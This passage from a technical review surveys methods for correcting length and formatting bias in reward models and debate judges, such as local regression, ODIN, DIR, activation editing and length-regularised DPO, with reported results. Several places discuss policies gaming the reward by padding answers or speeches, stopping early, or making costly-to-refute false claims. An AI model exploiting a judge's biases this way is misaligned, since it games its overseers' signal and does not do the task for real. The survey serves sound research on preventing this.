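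None of the other remedies worked in every setting. A higher KL coefficient shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens but also lowered the win rate against standard PPO to 45%. Discarding long outputs worked tolerably on WebGPT but failed to converge elsewhere. Balancing the preference data by length before training the reward model gave the best single result, a 57% win rate on Stack with answers of only 148 tokens, but its win rate on RLCD was 44%.

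The failures on WebGPT may have happened because the length penalty left the policy with little to learn from. Among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. If training on an adjusted verdict stalls, the trainer should check whether the raw verdict measured much besides length before concluding that the adjustment is at fault.

The direction of the length bias also depends on what the reward model is trained to judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained one to judge harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short. A judge instructed to find the more honest debater may therefore have a different length bias from one instructed to find the more helpful answer.

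Training with a linear length penalty can converge. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens and got shorter answers, but accuracy on open-ended questions fell.

Some newer penalties compare each answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model whose responses quickly grew longer when it was trained with a pairwise judge. The judge never saw the reasoning before the final answer, where most of the growth occurred, so its verbosity bias could not have directly rewarded that growth. Nvidia added a bonus for shorter responses and a penalty for longer ones, which sum to zero across the responses to each prompt, with separate coefficients for reasoning and answer. It gave a further bonus for conciseness only to high-quality responses, so that the model would not learn to write short,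 poor ones. If debaters also reason privately before they speak, any estimate of b should count only the words that the judge reads, and any penalty for private reasoning should be separate.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the reward by a length-dependent factor instead of subtracting a penalty. It measures length against the policy's current answers to the same prompt, so that harder prompts can have longer answers. Applied to a judge's log-odds, a multiplier would reward padding by the debater that is behind, because its log-odds are negative and shrinking them for a long speech moves them closer to zero. Multiplying the win probability would avoid this, but the two debaters' rewards would no longer add up to a constant.

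### Estimating the length effect by local regression

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the effect of length from the scores themselves. They assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. If m(ℓ) is the average reward of answers with length ℓ, the corrected difference between two answers is:

adjusted difference = r₁ − r₂ − [ m(ℓ₁) − m(ℓ₂) ]

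To estimate m for an answer of 1,500 characters, the method takes the scored answers closest to that length (a third of the set in the training experiments). It fits a straight line to their rewards, giving more weight to closer lengths, and reads off the line's value at 1,500. It then repeats the fit three times with less weight on outliers. The slope can vary with length, so the method does not need a single coefficient for all lengths. It needs no new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

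The method assumes that there are enough answers near every length, that the bias changes smoothly with length, and that two answers have the same expected true quality whatever their lengths. The third assumption is the most demanding. If longer answers are better on average, m includes that difference and the correction removes it.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives an example where length and quality are closely linked. Across 16,384 answers, a model's average score fell from 0.88 in the shortest tenth to 0.13 at the length cap. Accuracy fell about as much, from 0.92 to 0.14. Subtracting the average score at each length would have removed a difference that mostly reflected correctness.

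Huang and colleagues first tested their local regression correction on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The correction raised scores by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from a variant that subtracts a fixed penalty before the regression. Subtracting a penalty of 0.001 per character alone raised scores by 2.18 points, or by 2.75 points when they first put every model's scores on the same scale. Local regression therefore beat the rescaled linear penalty by only 0.18 points.

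RewardBench also favours this kind of correction. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in its hardest chat category, so a correction can raise a reward model's score by pushing it towards short answers. Huang and colleagues got their best average gain from local regression when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated effect.

Local regression adapts to differences between reward models better than a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character does. One of the 33 models gives scores in the hundreds, so the fixed penalty hardly affects them. Another had almost no length bias, and the fixed penalty made it favour short answers. Across all the models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.21 with the fixed penalty and to 0.02 with local regression.

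### Results after training

Huang and colleagues then used the corrected scores to choose training data. For each of 60,000 instructions, they scored five answers and paired the best with the worst. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for two language models, each combined with two reward models.

| Model and reward model | Before training | Original score | Fixed penalty | Local regression |
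|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.91 | 41.82 | 49.98 | 51.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.91 | 41.00 | 48.41 | 50.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 46.96 | 62.79 | 67.46 | 69.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 46.96 | 63.21 | 66.28 | 70.45 |

Both corrections beat the original score in all four cases, and local regression did best each time. In the first case, training on the original score lengthened the average answer from 1,967 to 2,404 characters, while local regression shortened it to 1,867.

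The gains are hard to interpret because the length-controlled win rate corrects for length in a similar way, so it may favour a model trained on length-corrected scores. Huang and colleagues also measured average performance on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, where this problem is smaller. Training lowered that average in every case, but by less when the scores were corrected. For Gemma with the GRM reward model, it fell from 63.69 to 55.28 with the original score and to 58.31 with local regression. In one of the four cases, the average fell slightly less with the fixed penalty than with local regression.

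The estimate in this experiment also did not become outdated, because Huang and colleagues collected all the answers before training and fitted the curve to them.

### Formatting and pairwise judges

The same regression works for any feature a program can count. When Huang and colleagues replaced length with the number of headers, lists and bold passages, the average gain on RewardBench was 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 from length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two features overlap, or that the regression should not have weighted them equally in selecting similar answers. Adjusting a verdict for more features may therefore make it worse, even though a debater could exploit each of them.

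The test most relevant to debate used GPT-4, AlpacaEval's pairwise judge. Huang and colleagues converted the judge's probabilities to log-odds, regressed the log-odds on the difference in length, and subtracted the fitted value. The result is the adjusted verdict, except that a fitted curve replaces the linear term b-hat · d.

The length correction raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's rankings and a February 2024 version of Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.927 to 0.974. With a larger version from August, the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.947. The gain was larger, from 0.917 to 0.965, when the August ranking was also corrected for length. Huang and colleagues did not train a policy on these corrected pairwise verdicts.

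The method needs little data. On RewardBench, using a random 5% of the pairs (about 150) improved accuracy nearly as much as using half of them. If judge verdicts behave similarly, a trainer could re-estimate the curve from each batch of a few hundred debates, although these more frequent estimates would still confound length with evidence.

### Fitting a curve to the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also estimate a curve, but use it to retrain the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

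- They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
- They train a small network of about 6,400 parameters that sees only an answer's length. Its loss function rewards a high correlation between its output and the reward model's score.
- They train the reward model further to predict preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's output. The two models take turns every eight steps, so the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

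The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A single linear coefficient would average over these ranges. Suppose a judge's bias adds 0.4 to a debater's log-odds per 100 words up to 250 words, and nothing after that. A straight line fitted to speeches of all lengths might give a b-hat of 0.2. After the correction, padding would still add 0.2 per 100 words up to 250 words, and beyond that the correction would subtract 0.2 per 100 words although the judge has no bias there. Speeches would drift towards 250 words unless the extra words changed the quality of the argument by more than 0.2 per 100. If the judge already penalises extra words in very long speeches, the linear correction would penalise those words again.

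Zhao and colleagues tested the length correction on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using preference data where the better answer was longer in 58% of pairs. With Qwen, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the better answer was longer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where it was shorter. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%, so a trainer who looked only at that figure would have seen no reason to adopt the correction.

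The retrained reward model nevertheless produced better policies by the length-controlled measure. With Qwen, the win rate against the starting model's answers rose from 68.25% to 72.59% when the reward model chose the best of eight samples, and from 58.56% to 62.17% under DPO. In both tests, FiMi-RM also beat a linear penalty and a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, the win rate rose from 58.80% to 67.42% and the average answer shrank from 1,285 to 999 characters. The GRPO test is closest to debate training because the policy writes new text as it learns, but its only baseline was the uncorrected reward model.

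There is weaker evidence that the curve's shape caused these gains. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, the best-of-eight win rate was 71.67%, only 0.92 points below the full method. Two other non-linear networks scored slightly below the straight line, and polynomial regression scored below the uncorrected reward model. Most of the benefit in this test seems to have come from reducing the correlation with length, rather than from the curve's shape. Zhao and colleagues also note that human preferences may depend partly on length, since people often rate thorough explanations more highly.

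### Applying the corrections to two speeches

In the earlier example, A wrote 350 words, B wrote 150, and the judge's log-odds for A were 0.5. The table applies each type of correction to that debate, again with invented settings.

| Correction | Amount subtracted | Adjusted log-odds for A | A's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty with σ = 1 and N = 250 words | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
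| Local regression, where debaters who write 200 words more average log-odds of 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Curve that rises by 0.4 per 100 words up to 250 words, then stays flat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

A wins under the curve correction, while B wins under the other two. Which result is right depends on the judge's actual bias.

Applying the linear penalty to both speeches and taking the difference is equivalent to setting b-hat to 100σ / N, with N in words. A trainer who recalculates σ during training would therefore change b-hat unintentionally. If the debates became closer and the judge's log-odds varied less, σ would fall and the penalty for padding would shrink, even though the judge's bias had not changed.

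Local regression on the length difference also fails to distinguish a debate of 350 words against 150 from one of 750 against 550, because the difference is 200 words in both. Under the curve in the table, the judge's bias is 0.4 in the first debate and zero in the second. If the two kinds of debate are equally common and otherwise balanced, the regression subtracts 0.2 from both, which is too little for the first and too much for the second. A trainer can avoid this by estimating the bias as a curve B over speech length and subtracting B(length of A) − B(length of B).

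To keep the game constant-sum, the trainer should include every debate in the regression twice, once from each side. The correction for writing 200 words more is then the opposite of the correction for writing 200 words less. In self-play, the average difference in quality between the two sides is zero over all debates, but it may not be zero among debates where one side wrote much more. The assumption behind local regression can therefore fail in self-play too.

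FiMi-RM is harder to apply to a debate judge. Its small network learns only to correlate with the reward, and correlation doesn't depend on scale, so its output could be ten times too large or have the wrong sign. A trainer would have to rescale that output before subtracting it from a verdict, for instance by regressing the judge's log-odds on it. The trainer could instead retrain the judge, as Zhao and colleagues retrained the reward model, but that requires labelled debates and access to the judge's weights.

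### Opponents who adapt

In all these experiments, the reward for an answer sometimes depended on a group of other answers, but no opponent read the answer and replied to it. Too strong a length correction encourages a model trained on single answers to leave things out. In a debate, the opponent can attack the omission, so short answers might be rewarded less than these experiments suggest. An opponent can also point out padding, and a judge who takes the complaint seriously would have a lower b than one who reads each text alone.

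A length correction can also be less safe in debate, where a policy might learn to make false claims that take its opponent many words to refute. These experiments could not show whether this would happen, because a single-answer model has no opponent.

These experiments mostly measured success by whether a language model preferred the trained model's answers to fixed ones, whereas debate is supposed to help a judge reach the right answer. To measure the effect of an adaptive opponent, a trainer could use the same correction in two runs, one against a frozen copy of the debater and one in self-play, and compare speech lengths and the judge's accuracy.

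## Experiments with reward models that separate length from quality

Most of the corrections described so far subtract something from the reward model's score without changing the model. Developers can also train the reward model to keep length out of its score, so they have no length coefficient to set during reinforcement learning.

In 2023, Shen and colleagues proposed an early design called product-of-experts debiasing. A small reward model learns the biases in the preference data so that a larger one can learn the true reward. Most later designs use a single network.

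### ODIN's two heads

An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, its features, and a final linear layer called a head turns the features into one score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two heads on the same features. One gives a quality score Q and the other a length score L. The training loss has three parts:

- The ranking loss makes the sum of the two scores predict which answer people preferred. It equals −log σ[(Q₁ + L₁) − (Q₂ + L₂)], where answer 1 is the preferred one and σ is the logistic function.
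- The length loss is |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length), computed within each training batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when Q has no linear relation to length and L follows length perfectly.
- The orthogonality loss is the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weights. It pushes the heads to read different directions in the features.

Chen and Zhu's team gave all three parts equal weight. They also normalised each head's weights, because the quality head could otherwise reduce the orthogonality loss just by shrinking to zero. After training they discarded the length head and used only Q as the reward.

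They trained the model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by people. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

| Accuracy on test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Preferred answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, so by that measure the separation worked almost perfectly. But the quality head was still less accurate than chance when the preferred answer was shorter. These figures imply that it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

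The two results are compatible because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose two speeches on an easy question have 100 and 200 words and score 1 and 2, while two speeches on a hard question have 300 and 400 words and score 0.5 and 1.5. An extra 100 words raises the score by 1 in both debates, but the correlation across all four speeches is zero. A debate reward depends on comparing speeches within each debate, so a pooled correlation is the wrong way to check it for length bias.

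To test the ODIN reward, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's ratings against average answer length. The best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model at average lengths of 210 tokens or more, both with PPO and with a simpler algorithm, ReMax. The ordinary reward model had the larger search budget, and some of its runs used length penalties. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's answers to those of policies trained with a length penalty.

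Lamparth and colleagues point out that GPT-4 mostly compared each policy with the starting model. The only direct comparison was with the length-penalised policy rather than an uncorrected one. They also cite a re-implementation on WebGPT data that showed no advantage. The re-implemented policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261).

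### Pairs that vary length and content separately

A second re-implementation of ODIN did much worse. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built it on a 3-billion-parameter model as a baseline for their own method, which changes the training data instead of the architecture. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers either to change the length but keep the content, for instance by adding or deleting filler, or to change the content but keep the length, for instance by removing details or substituting information.

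They used the first kind to look for length bias. When a reward model preferred answer A to answer B, they rewrote A to B's length or B to A's length and scored the pair again. They flagged a pair when more than half of its rewrites reversed the preference, which happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. They had selected pairs where the preferred answer was much longer, so the share in ordinary data is probably lower.

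For each flagged pair, they added examples that favoured B over the rewritten A. They also added examples that favoured an original answer over a degraded version of the same length. They trained the reward model on about 412,000 such examples and used it to produce the policies in the last row of this table. The win rates are against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length relative to starting model |
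|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.7% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Original reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 99% |
| ODIN re-implementation | 11.3% | 12.2% | 50% |
| Counterfactual pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 54% |

The policy trained with counterfactual pairs has a higher raw win rate than the others despite its shorter answers, so the length-controlled metric alone can't explain its success. The new data raised the reward model's accuracy from 25% to 49% on pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer, and from 48.6% to 50.6% on RewardBench, but guessing would score about 50% on both. The data removed the reward model's preference for length, but the model showed little ability to recognise quality on these tests, so it is unclear why the policy improved so much.

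*RRM* (2024) also augments the preference data, to try to remove even artefacts that nobody has identified. Kim and colleagues object that such augmentation doesn't produce pairs that differ in length but have the same content. For debate, pairs of the same length with different content may be more valuable. A trainer could replace the evidence in a speech with general remarks of equal length and teach the judge to prefer the original.

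Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, ran a test that a debate trainer could adapt. They replaced each prompt with an empty or unrelated one and had the reward model compare the same two answers again. Its preference stayed the same in over 85% of cases. One model's accuracy was 62.8% with the right prompts, 65.2% with empty ones and 60.9% with unrelated ones, so it was hardly using the prompt.

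One method adds length instructions to the preference data so that the reward model learns to treat a requested length separately from the meaning of the answer. A debate judge could learn a stated word limit this way, but it wouldn't learn to detect padding in a speech within the limit.

### Penalising non-linear dependence

A score can depend heavily on length without correlating with it. If the reward peaks at 300 words and falls off evenly on both sides, the correlation may be zero, yet a debater would learn to write 300 words regardless of how much it had to say. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are fully independent. Their method, DIR, trains the reward model to maximise:

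I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; which answer is longer)

The first term is the information that the prompt and answers give about the preference, and maximising an estimate of it amounts to minimising the usual ranking loss. For the second term, a small classifier uses the difference between the reward model's features for the two answers to predict which is longer. The penalty measures how much better the classifier fits the real labels than labels shuffled between pairs. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model.

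On RM-Bench, a benchmark with answers in several styles, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Length accounted for 28% of the variance in reward before and 22% after. The change may be small because the classifier learns only which answer is longer, not by how much. The training data may also be a reason, since its preferred answers were already shorter on average, and a penalty fitted to such data might not remove a preference for length elsewhere.

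The policies nevertheless improved. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after PPO training, from two different starting models.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.83 | 55.68 |
| Length penalty | 61.36 | 56.54 |
| Product of experts | 63.14 | 57.85 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 59.25 |

Over three quarters of DIR's gain in the first column comes from one trivia benchmark, where the score rose from 32.64 to 55.86. The gain in the second column is spread more evenly across benchmarks. With the first starting model, DIR's answers to a separate set of chat prompts averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. DIR's reward model trained better policies even though its scores still correlated strongly with length. The re-implementations of ODIN, which is designed to remove that correlation, produced either no gain or a loss. The experiments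 used different models and data, but they give little reason to choose a debate judge by its length correlation alone.

DIR also reduces formatting bias. Li and colleagues added false labels to a preference dataset so that a bold version of an answer beat an identical plain one in 0.7% of pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on these data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51.2%. Scores rose in three of RewardBench's four categories but fell from 98.3 to 93.0 in the fourth. If a debate judge is as sensitive as the ordinary reward model, a small number of verdicts that reward emphasis could teach it a strong bias.

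### Editing a trained reward model

Retraining a reward model takes preference data and computing time. Some researchers instead change a trained model's internal activations while it scores an answer, which requires access to its weights.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) aimed to reduce reward model bias related to five style features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the wording of the question. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature and fixed each neuron's activity at its median. The edit affects under 2% of neurons.

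The edit rarely lowered a score, but it also changed little. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, the edit raised one reward model's accuracy from 77.93% to 78.02%, whereas a plain length penalty raised it to 85.12%. The length penalty did better even on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks (77.32%, against 72.16% for the edit). Policies trained on the edited scores usually had slightly higher win rates, both raw and length-controlled, but their answers were about as long as before. The edit seems to avoid a trade-off mainly because it leaves most of the length bias in place.

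In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. They compared 500 answers with copies stripped of Markdown formatting and picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the markup. Setting those features to zero raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Most formatting features were in the first few layers, which suggests that the model detects markup early. The same procedure might work for emphatic language in speeches, if someone can remove the emphasis without changing the claims.

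Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed a single direction from the activations. They averaged a reward model's activations over verbose correct answers to school mathematics problems, did the same for concise correct answers, and took the difference as the length direction p. For an activation h, the edited version is:

h − (p · h) p

The verbose answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one of ordinary length, before and after the edit.

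| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favoured verbose answers. The other four penalised them, perhaps because their developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias. A debate judge built on a recent model could therefore have a negative b, meaning that it penalises length. Subtracting a length term to correct for the usual bias would then increase that penalty.

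Fein and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark they had not used to find the direction. The rank correlation between scores and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. They interpret the rise as a partial reversal of AllenAI-Llama-8B's overcorrection, which fits the model's low accuracy on verbose correct answers. However, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8% to 77.9%.

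Fein and colleagues also compared their edit with the local regression of Huang and colleagues, using 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. Local regression cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but left the correlation among answers to the same prompt at 0.116, slightly above the uncorrected 0.10. The edit, with a length direction fitted to this kind of prompt, cut the same-prompt correlation to 0.035. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and essentially all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

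The same technique worked better on expressions of uncertainty. Prefixing a correct answer with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, so a debater who admits a real doubt could lose reward. Removing one direction nearly eliminated the effect. The technique failed for sycophancy, because edits that reduced agreement with users' mistakes also reduced agreement when users were right.

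Like the other corrections, these edits also risk bias substitution.

### What a two-head debate judge would need

A two-head judge would read a whole debate and output a quality score and a length score for debater A, both in log-odds. Their sum would predict the raw verdict, and the quality score alone would be the adjusted verdict. The game would stay constant-sum if the judge also read each debate with the speakers swapped and the trainer used half the difference between the two quality scores.

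Training it would require counting the words that each debater showed the judge. The length loss should use the difference between the two counts, because using absolute lengths would repeat the pooling problem in ODIN.

The judge would also need a quality label for each debate. The easiest label to get is an existing judge's raw verdict. The two heads would then split that verdict into a part that follows length and a part that doesn't, and the quality score would include the existing judge's other errors. For questions with known answers, the label could instead be which debater was right. That label is cleaner, but the heads would then learn which side tends to be right rather than which argued better. These questions may also be easier than the ones debate is meant for.

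Pairs of transcripts that differ in a single speech would help separate length from content. The altered speech could make the same points in more words, or keep the same length but contain less evidence. Kim and colleagues' pipeline could produce both kinds of pair. However, the opponent's reply may no longer fit a rewritten speech, so the trainer would have to regenerate the later turns or rewrite only the debate's final speeches.

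Small batches could be a problem. Even when two quantities are unrelated, their correlation in a batch of n examples varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 / √(n − 1). This is 0.09 for ODIN's batches of 128 but 0.26 for batches of 16. Debate transcripts are long and may force small batches, and the length loss would then mostly respond to noise. The trainer could accumulate quality scores and lengths over several batches before computing the correlation.

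### Whether zero correlation is the right aim

Requiring zero correlation with length removes too much when longer speeches contain more evidence. In the earlier example where every extra 100 words carried evidence, the length head would capture the value of that evidence along with the judge's bias, and the trainer would discard both.

Several of these researchers reject zero correlation between quality scores and length as a general goal. Cai and colleagues argue that separating the two is not always reasonable, because length can be part of what makes an answer good. Lamparth and colleagues describe a variant of ODIN that keeps the length head and learns from the prompt how much weight to give it. In a debate, this could allow longer speeches on questions that need more evidence, but if the preference data include padded answers that were preferred, the model would also learn to reward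 padding on those questions.

Fein and colleagues aim only for length to make no difference when correctness is fixed. The equivalent for debate is a judge whose b is zero. Such a judge can still favour longer speeches overall if they contain better arguments. The earlier test, with the same speech restated at two lengths, would check directly whether b is zero.

A trainer without restated speeches could measure some of the evidence instead. A quotation checker like the one Khan and colleagues used could count each speech's verified quotations, and the length loss could then apply only to the part of the length difference that this count doesn't explain. Debaters might respond by adding genuine but irrelevant quotations, so the count would have to include only relevant ones.

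## Experiments with preference objectives that contain a length term

Some training methods never produce a reward score from which a length penalty could be subtracted, so any correction for length has to go into the loss function used to train the policy. Most experiments of this kind use direct preference optimisation, which researchers have also used to train debaters.

### Direct preference optimisation

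Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It trains a policy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model.

The method starts from the usual goal of a high reward with a KL penalty of strength β. For a known reward r, the policy that best meets this goal is:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

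r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy makes much more likely than the reference model does. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. If s(y) stands for β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) and σ for the logistic function, the loss is:

−log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) )

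Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred answer and half as likely to produce the rejected one. The difference in implicit reward is 0.1 · log 8, or about 0.21, so the policy assigns the observed preference a probability of 55%, which training increases.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO lengthens answers much more than the length differences in its training data would explain. They trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only about 4 tokens longer than rejected ones in the dialogues (79.6 against 75.7) and 3 tokens longer in the summaries, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

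This was hard to predict from the training data, where the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. But length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward on answers that the trained policies wrote. Anyone who trains a debater with DPO should therefore test for length bias on new speeches from the current debater.

### Adding a length penalty to DPO

To correct for length, Park and colleagues replace the reward r(y) with r(y) − α · length(y), where α is the charge per token. The best policy becomes:

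π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( ( r(y) − α · length(y) ) / β ) / Z

Solving for r, which still drives the human preferences, moves the length term to the other side and changes its sign:

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z + α · length(y)

The loss of length-regularised DPO is then:

−log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) + α · [ length(preferred) − length(rejected) ] )

The plus sign is correct, even though the length term acts as a penalty. When the preferred answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. With a minus sign, the policy would have to favour long answers even more strongly to fit the same data.

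At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero. If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 40 tokens longer, the model predicts the preference with 60% probability, and the update is proportional to the remaining 0.40. If the preferred answer is 40 tokens shorter, the predicted probability is 40% and the update is proportional to 0.60. The pair with the shorter preferred answer therefore has 1.5 times as much influence.

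In the linear verdict model, α is b-hat, the estimated length bias, expressed per token. An α of 0.01 subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds for every 100 tokens, which is a strong correction. Park and colleagues tried several values of α instead of estimating the bias. They report the values for summaries inconsistently, as 0.05 in one place and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another, so their settings are little help in deciding how large a correction should be.

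GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. The penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is still a fairly good result, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and the penalised models had lost that advantage.

The penalty's advantage is clearer when answers are of equal length. A high β also keeps answers short, but it does so by holding the policy close to the reference model, whereas the length penalty leaves the policy free to change in other ways. Penalised models with a low β wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models with a β of 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries.

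In one dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, and further training only made answers longer and moved the policy further from the reference model. The model trained with a length penalty improved throughout two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence from the reference model.

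### Averaging log-probabilities

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, change how the policy's own score depends on length. SimPO has no reference model. It scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin m:

−log σ( β · average(preferred) − β · average(rejected) − m )

A speech's total log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, so it usually falls as the speech gets longer. Suppose a 100-token speech averages −1.0 per token and a 300-token speech averages −0.8, which gives totals of −100 and −240. If the judge prefers the longer speech, training with a loss that uses totals has to close a gap of 140, whereas with averages the longer speech is already ahead by 0.2.

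Normalising therefore removes a distortion in how the loss measures the policy, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias. If a judge prefers a padded speech to a concise version of it, SimPO still trains the policy to favour the padded one. Length-regularised DPO attributes part of that preference to length, so the policy learns less from it.

Without length normalisation, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another, and the models wrote long, repetitive answers. The correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without normalisation and 0.34 with it. It was 0.59 for ordinary DPO, which cancels some of the effect of length by dividing by the reference model's probability. However, DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, so this correlation predicts answer length poorly.

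Meng and colleagues also tested length-regularised DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with raw win rates in brackets.

| Starting model | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 (12.5) | 17.4 (12.8) | 21.5 (20.8) |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 (24.9) | 27.3 (24.5) | 32.1 (34.8) |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 (15.5) | 17.6 (14.4) | 22.0 (20.3) |
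| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 (37.9) | 41.1 (37.8) | 44.7 (40.5) |

SimPO won in every setting, but normalisation is not its only difference from DPO. It also has the margin m, which accounted for 4.7 points of its score in the first row and 1.2 in the second. It has no KL penalty, which Meng and colleagues warn could in principle lead to reward hacking, although they saw no collapse with careful tuning.

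### Learning to stop early

Length normalisation can create a new shortcut. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (*REFA*, 2024) start from the conjecture that later tokens in a coherent text are often easier to predict, so a longer text tends to have a higher average log-probability. They support it with a plot showing that two base models' average uncertainty falls as answers get longer.

The loss penalizes a high average log-probability for rejected answers. If short answers have lower averages, the policy can reduce the loss by ending bad answers early instead of learning what is wrong with them. The rejected answers in a fixed dataset can't change length, so there the shortcut must work by raising the probability of stopping early. This lowers the probability of any rejected text that continues, and the policy may then stop early in its own answers too.

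To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues penalise the probability of stopping at an answer's last token. The penalty grows with how much shorter the answer is than the longest answer to the same prompt. A stronger penalty produced longer answers, and a moderate one gave the best win rates. The best version of REFA beat SimPO's length-controlled win rates by 3.1 points on the Mistral base model and 4.6 on the Llama one. The gain doesn't come from the stopping penalty alone, because this version also learned from several answers per prompt.

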